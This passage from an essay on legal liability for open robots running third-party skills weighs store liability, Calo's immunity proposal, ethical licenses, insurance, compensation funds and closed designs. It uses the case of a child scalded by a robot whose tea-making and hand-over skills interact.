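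A store that is immune from liability might still review some skills for other reasons, such as protecting its reputation. Making the store liable only for skills it has reviewed discourages this, because checking a skill exposes it to liability. Liability for careless review gives the store a good reason to check, but a victim still collects only 2% if a careful reviewer missed the danger. Courts would also have to decide what careful review of a robot skill involves.

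Liability for every listed skill compensates victims and makes review worthwhile. Its weakness is the cost of €12,800 per skill, which no hobbyist would pay to publish a free one. The store could keep free skills by limiting them to less dangerous functions, such as dances on a desktop robot.

Websites faced the same problem in 1995, when a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for users' posts, partly because it screened them. Congress responded with Section 230, which protects websites whether or not they screen. In an earlier blog post, *Robotics & The Law*, Calo suggested considering similar immunity for harm attributable to a robot's safety features.

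Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, describes a related problem as a "perfection tax". Under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American product liability law, a malfunction is a departure from what the manufacturer intended. If a maker programs a robot never to give hot drinks to children, every failure of that rule is a malfunction, however careful the design, so the maker could be worse off in court than one that never wrote the rule.

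Calo's immunity for safety features would remove this penalty, but it could also protect a maker that installed a careless temperature check. A simpler rule would make the maker liable for the scald whether or not it tried to prevent it. A check that worked nine times out of ten would then save the maker money.

### A license that restricts harmful uses

Diana Cooper, then a law student at the University of Ottawa, proposed using contracts to deal with open robots. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes her Ethical Robot License, which would allocate liability between makers and users. Designers would have to make data collection opt-in, and people who modified a robot would record their changes in a central database. The license would restrict some military uses and ban using robots as weapons, giving them self-defense capabilities, and using them for certain police functions such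 as surveillance and interrogation.

*An exploration of innovation in open licensing for robotics* (Cooper, 2014) accepts that letting people modify robots freely could speed up innovation, but warns that this may cause trouble for the original developers. Cooper argues that makers need limits on modification before they will support openness. At the conference, Brad Templeton objected that open-source communities value the freedom to use and change technology as they like. Cooper agreed that the license wouldn't physically stop anyone from breaking it.

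Similar licenses have since become common for AI models. Lancaster University's *AI* reports that more than 35,000 models on Hugging Face use OpenRAIL licenses, which restrict harmful uses. This is good evidence that developers will adopt such terms, though it doesn't show how many users obey them.

Cooper's license would do little for the scalded child. Serving tea isn't a banned use, and the license wouldn't bind a child who never agreed to it. The database could help the family find out who had changed which part of the robot. But if the license moved liability from the maker to a hobbyist, the family would again be suing someone who has only €20,000.

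### Insurance and compensation funds

Calo recognized that owners might also be unable to pay, and suggested encouraging or requiring them to buy insurance. The amount of cover would depend on the robot's strength, mobility and autonomy, what the owner planned to do with it, and whether children or pets lived in the home. If one robot in 10,000 caused a €1,000,000 injury each year, the expected cost would be €100 per robot per year, plus administrative costs.

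Ordinary liability insurance might not pay for the tea accident, because it covers only what the owner legally owes. An owner who installed two approved skills and did nothing careless may owe nothing. For insurance to cover such accidents, the law would have to make owners liable without fault or require a policy that pays victims directly.

Calo also worried that owners would buy minimal cover and add something dangerous later. A modern store could largely solve this by telling the insurer which skills are on each robot. The premium could then rise when an owner added "Hand over" to a robot that already had "Make tea", although owners might not want an insurer to have a list of everything their robot does at home.

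A compensation fund would collect money from makers and pay victims without a lawsuit, as the American fund for childhood vaccine injuries does. Hubbard objects that people who propose such funds for driverless cars leave out hard questions such as which accidents count, whether to pay for pain, and how to coordinate payments with other benefits. If society wants to spread these costs, Hubbard prefers insurance that pays for the policyholder's own injuries, as no-fault car insurance does. That insurance still wouldn't cover a visiting child unless the policy included guests.

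The way the fund charges makers also affects their incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose every maker pays €100 per robot per year, and one of them could halve its injuries with a temperature sensor that costs €20 per year. With a flat charge, the maker would bear the whole cost of the sensor and receive almost none of the savings. If the charge were based on each maker's own accident record, the sensor would cut this maker's charge by €50.

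Hubbard notes that laws granting near-total immunity usually come with safety regulation and some other compensation for victims. Calo's insurance proposal would partly provide that compensation. Hartzog (2015), in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, favors the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, as the regulator, partly because it tends to regulate new technologies lightly. The agency expects companies to have evidence for their advertising, so it could ask a store that claims to test every skill for proof. This would put pressure on stores that exaggerate their checks, but would have less effect on a store that promised nothing.

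### Robots without third-party skills

A maker can avoid many of these disputes by writing every skill itself. A victim then has one company to sue, and that company can test its skills together before selling them. iRobot's co-founder Colin Angle argued in 2006 that homes would have many simple robots, each designed for a particular task, instead of one humanoid maid.

Closing the robot could also reduce deliberate misuse. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) examines how people can use openly shared robotics for harmful purposes that its developers never intended. It calls for an informed debate among roboticists, which is not an argument for closing every robot.

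The main drawback is that nobody supplies skills the maker doesn't think of or can't sell profitably. People with rare disabilities could lose the most, because few companies will write a skill for a hundred customers. Owners may also break the restrictions. Sony's AIBO robot dog was closed at first, but its owners bypassed the controls and shared their own programs. Angle's company, iRobot, later changed course too. Calo's *The Need to Be Open* describes an iRobot prototype designed to run third-party apps. Calo advocates openness, and he discloses in the paper an advisory role with a robot app store.

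A maker could also close only the dangerous functions to outsiders. Outsiders could still supply dances and games, but only the maker could supply skills involving boiling water, knives or physical support. This would protect the child from a stranger's "Make tea" skill, though the maker's own version might be no safer.

### When neither skill is at fault

Liability is hardest to assign when "Make tea" and "Hand over" both work as documented, their authors tested them sensibly, and the child is scalded only because the robot has both skills. *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), a reply to Calo, points out that robot software may be "the work of many hands", which spreads responsibility for what the robot does.

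| Rule | Compensation for the child | Who gains by preventing the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Authors pay for faulty skills | None | Nobody |
| Calo's immunity | Only through insurance or the design exception | The maker, if the exception applies |
| Maker pays if it omitted a worthwhile precaution | Full, if the family can prove it | The maker, for precautions it should have known about |
| Maker pays regardless of fault | Full | The maker |
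| Fund with a flat charge | Up to the fund's limit | Almost nobody |
| Fund with charges based on accidents | Up to the fund's limit | The maker |

Making both authors pay regardless of fault would raise only €40,000 if each had €20,000. It would also punish them for a combination that they couldn't see but the maker can. If the maker has to pay for the injury, it has a reason to look for dangerous pairs that nobody has reported yet.

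Hubbard's objection to strict liability for driverless cars also applies to robots that run third-party skills, because the law needs a test for which accidents the maker must pay for. The maker shouldn't pay when an owner deliberately uses the robot to throw tea at someone. A workable test might hold the maker liable for injuries that occur when the robot carries out an ordinary request using skills from the maker's own store. The maker could then account for that cost when setting prices and choosing skills for the store.

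If the owner installed both skills from elsewhere, the maker had no chance to review them and earned nothing from them. This case is closer to the open robot that Calo wanted to protect, and a limited immunity is easier to defend. The maker should still be liable if the runtime lacked a cheap and obvious safeguard. If the runtime was sound, only a fund or an insurance policy that pays regardless of fault would compensate the child.
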